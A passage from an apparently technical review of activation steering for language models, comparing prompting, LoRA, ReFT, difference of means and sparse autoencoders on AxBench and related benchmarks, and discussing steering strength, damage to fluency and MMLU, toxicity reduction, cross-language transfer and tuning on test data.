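The combined score is 0 if any of the three scores is 0, so a fluent, relevant answer without the concept gets 0. An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
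| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights. LoReFT trains an edit to a few directions in the activations, and ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains a single direction. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to break activations down into thousands of directions, many of which have a recognisable meaning.

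Prompting improved sharply with model size, while difference of means stayed far behind. But a direction that is poor at producing a concept can still be very good at recognising it. Difference of means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contains a concept. Given one text with the concept and one without, it scored the one with the concept higher about 94% of the time.

The contrast sets may have put difference of means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, and the negative ones were Gemma's own answers to other instructions. The vector therefore also includes the difference between the two models' writing, a confound similar to the one in the experiments on authors' styles.

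### Replies from 2026

*AxBench* prompted several objections. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that its concepts come from sparse autoencoders and are often very narrow, and that its instructions were not designed to test particular concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, and chooses a separate steering strength for each direction it tests.

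A different response is to learn from prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same answers through a model with and without a steering instruction and subtracted the activations. The instruction changed some tokens a lot and others hardly at all, which a constant vector can't imitate. Their replacement is

$$x'=x+\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)\,z$$

where $z$ is the steering direction, and $w$ and $b$ are trained so that the edits resemble those of a successful prompt. A token with a negative $w\cdot x+b$ stays as it is. The version that edits every layer, A-PSR, compared favourably with prompting on *AxBench*.

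That advantage shrinks when the test includes more kinds of damage. In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They measured the presence of the concept as Wu and colleagues did, and averaged eleven kinds of damage, each divided by its range. A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with average damage of 0.11 and 0.12 respectively. No activation method had a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more damage. Someone who needs the strongest possible effect might still accept the extra damage.

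Yang and colleagues also removed the confound in the contrast sets by pairing answers to the same instruction, both written by the same model. Difference of means was still weak, and methods that train the vector generally did better. But Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20. In *AxBench*, difference of means did worse at layer 20 than at layer 10 in the smaller model, so a search over layers would probably have narrowed the gap.

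The largest model in these comparisons has 9 billion parameters. Prompting improved much more than difference of means did from 2 to 9 billion parameters, so there is no sign yet that the gap closes as models get larger.

### Why more strength stops helping

Normalization gives one reason why strong steering does damage. Suppose a steering vector is as long as a token's activation vector and at right angles to it. After steering at strength $\alpha$, the cosine between the new vector and the original is

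$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

This is 0.71 at strength 1, 0.32 at 3 and 0.10 at 10. RMS normalization then divides the vector by its size, so at strength 10 the next layer receives almost the same vector for every token in any prompt.

The measurements in *AxBench* are consistent with this. For every steering method, relevance to the instruction fell steadily as steering strength rose. The presence of the concept rose and then fell at the earlier layers, but mostly kept rising at the later ones.

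Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, compared ways to set the steering strength at each token of an answer. They steered the attention heads of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model towards other languages, safe or unsafe answers, and formal or informal writing. Steering only the first token was too weak. When the model was asked in English to name two types of desert and steered towards Italian this way, it began with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English, producing "Due to the arid climate". Steering every token at strength 1 gave a good Italian answer, while strength 4 gave Italian words that made no sense. Gradually lowering the strength over the answer kept most of the effect with less damage.

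The best strength depended on the property, so a strength that works for one is a poor default for another. With the gradually falling strength, high values were usable for steering towards another language, but even weak steering for formality raised perplexity a lot.

### Random text is not toxic

A model can score well on the target behaviour even when steering has badly damaged its general abilities. In the LinEAS experiments, applying contrastive activation addition at every layer of DeepSeek-7B reduced toxic continuations from 4.30% to 0.07%, by far the lowest figure for that model. But perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.49 to more than 1,000, and the MMLU score fell from 48.3% to 23.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Rodríguez and colleagues treat such results as invalid, noting that random sentences would also count as non-toxic.

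Perplexity can also be misleading, because repetitive text is easy to predict and can therefore lower it. For this reason, *One Vector or Many?* also counts how many four-word sequences in each answer are distinct. The perplexity measure that Scalena and colleagues used has a different weakness, because it tests how well the steered model predicts a good reference answer. By that measure, the fluent English answer about deserts was much worse (26.75 above the reference) than the nonsensical Italian one (5.09), because the model that wrote English gave Italian text a low probability.

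It is fairer to compare two methods at equal target behaviour or equal damage than at equal strength. This requires running each method at several strengths and plotting the behaviour against the damage. Changing the basis of comparison can reverse the ranking, as it did for the selective map in *One Vector or Many?*. On Granite, the selective map at strength 3 had a median perplexity 17% higher than difference of means at the same strength, but 12.5% lower at equal toxicity.

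The choice of prompt matters just as much when prompting is the baseline. Rodríguez and colleagues put the same sentence, asking for a non-toxic continuation, before every text. Toxicity rose from 4.00% to 4.60% in Gemma-2-2B and from 3.92% to 6.80% in Qwen-7B. Wu and colleagues used instruction-tuned models and had a language model write a prompt for each concept, which may explain why prompting did so much better in their tests.

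### Choosing better examples

Ordinary difference of means gives every example equal weight, although some show the behaviour much more clearly than others. Dixon and colleagues weight examples by their estimated influence on the concept. They start from a sentence with two endings, one with the concept and one without. For example, "She looked out the window and saw an elegant tall" could continue with "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". They then estimate how much a small amount of extra training on each example would favour the first ending, without actually retraining the model. At each layer, they standardise these scores $s_i$ and turn them into weights:

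$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

An example with a score of 2 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with a score of 0 when the temperature $\tau$ is 1, and 1.6 times the weight when $\tau$ is 4.

Dixon and colleagues used the weights in AcT and LinEAS. The table gives the MMLU score and the percentage of outputs that a language model classified as toxic.

| Method | Toxic, Gemma-2-2B | MMLU, Gemma-2-2B | Toxic, Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B |
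|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 34.4% | 55.0% | 26.8% | 56.2% |
| AcT | 8.3% | 52.4% | 25.7% | 51.7% |
| AcT, weighted | 3.1% | 43.8% | 17.7% | 27.6% |
| LinEAS | 9.5% | 52.0% | 10.1% | 55.4% |
| LinEAS, weighted | 1.8% | 52.0% | 5.2% | 55.4% |

Weighting lowered toxicity with both LinEAS and AcT. With LinEAS it barely reduced general performance, but with AcT, Llama's MMLU score dropped nearly to chance. The gains for LinEAS were smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts, where toxicity fell from 4.1% to 3.4% in Gemma and from 4.7% to 3.9% in Llama.

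Weighting raised AcT's success rate at inducing concepts such as "balloon" or "church" in Gemma only from 70.8% to 72.1%, while the MMLU score fell from 46.6% to 26.7%. The weighted map may simply change the activations more. Dixon and colleagues ran these tests at a fixed strength of 1 and leave a comparison at equal perplexity to future work.

### Damage to other behaviours

Steering can also cause unintended changes in behaviour. If the directions for two behaviours have a cosine of 0.3, a push of length 10 along one also moves the activation by 3 along the other. Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which steering changed social bias, refusals and susceptibility to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

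These side effects sometimes help. In the researchers' own tests, some weak interventions improved scores on tasks unrelated to the target, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the gains. A general disturbance would have done similar harm in both directions, so the vectors probably contained something related to the other tasks.

Testing in new languages reveals damage that English tests miss. Yang and colleagues set each method's strength using English instructions, then tested it on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. The table shows how each score, on a scale from 0 to 2, changed from the unsteered Gemma-2-2B, with English first and the average of the other four languages second.

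| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.40 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

Difference of means introduced the concept just as well in the other languages, but it damaged relevance and fluency more than twice as much. If we checked only for the concept, the vector would appear to transfer perfectly.

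### Tuning on the test

Researchers in both fields have sometimes chosen settings using the same data they used for the final score. In domain generalization, the target domain is supposed to be unseen, so settings shouldn't be chosen by accuracy on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and reported results for three such rules. They label the one that uses the target domain an oracle.

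Researchers vary in how carefully they choose settings for steering methods. Tan and colleagues chose the layer using a separate tenth of the data. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose among 14 strengths and five others to calculate the final score. Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method using the full English test set and acknowledge that this may inflate the results. Rodríguez and colleagues report the best type of layer for LinEAS, AcT and inference-time intervention. They also searched for a good strength for inference-time intervention, but left contrastive activation addition at strength 1.

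The resulting error depends on how much data each choice is based on. Suppose 14 strengths are equally good, and scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. An average over five answers then has a standard error of 0.22, and the best of 14 independent averages would typically be about 0.38 too high. That is more than the average score of 0.24 for difference of means in *AxBench*. Averaging over 500 concepts doesn't remove the error, because the highest-scoring strength is chosen separately for each concept. Wu and colleagues avoided it by holding back five instructions. If one strength were chosen per method, using averages over 500 answers, the error would be only about 0.04. Neighbouring strengths often give similar answers, so the real errors are probably smaller in both cases.

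Even when done properly, tuning the steering strength takes work that the final scores don't reflect and that prompting doesn't need, since a prompt has no strength to choose. Trying 14 strengths on five instructions takes 70 scored answers for every new concept, and the search in *Steering LLMs?*, with 20 strengths and 20 instructions, takes 400.
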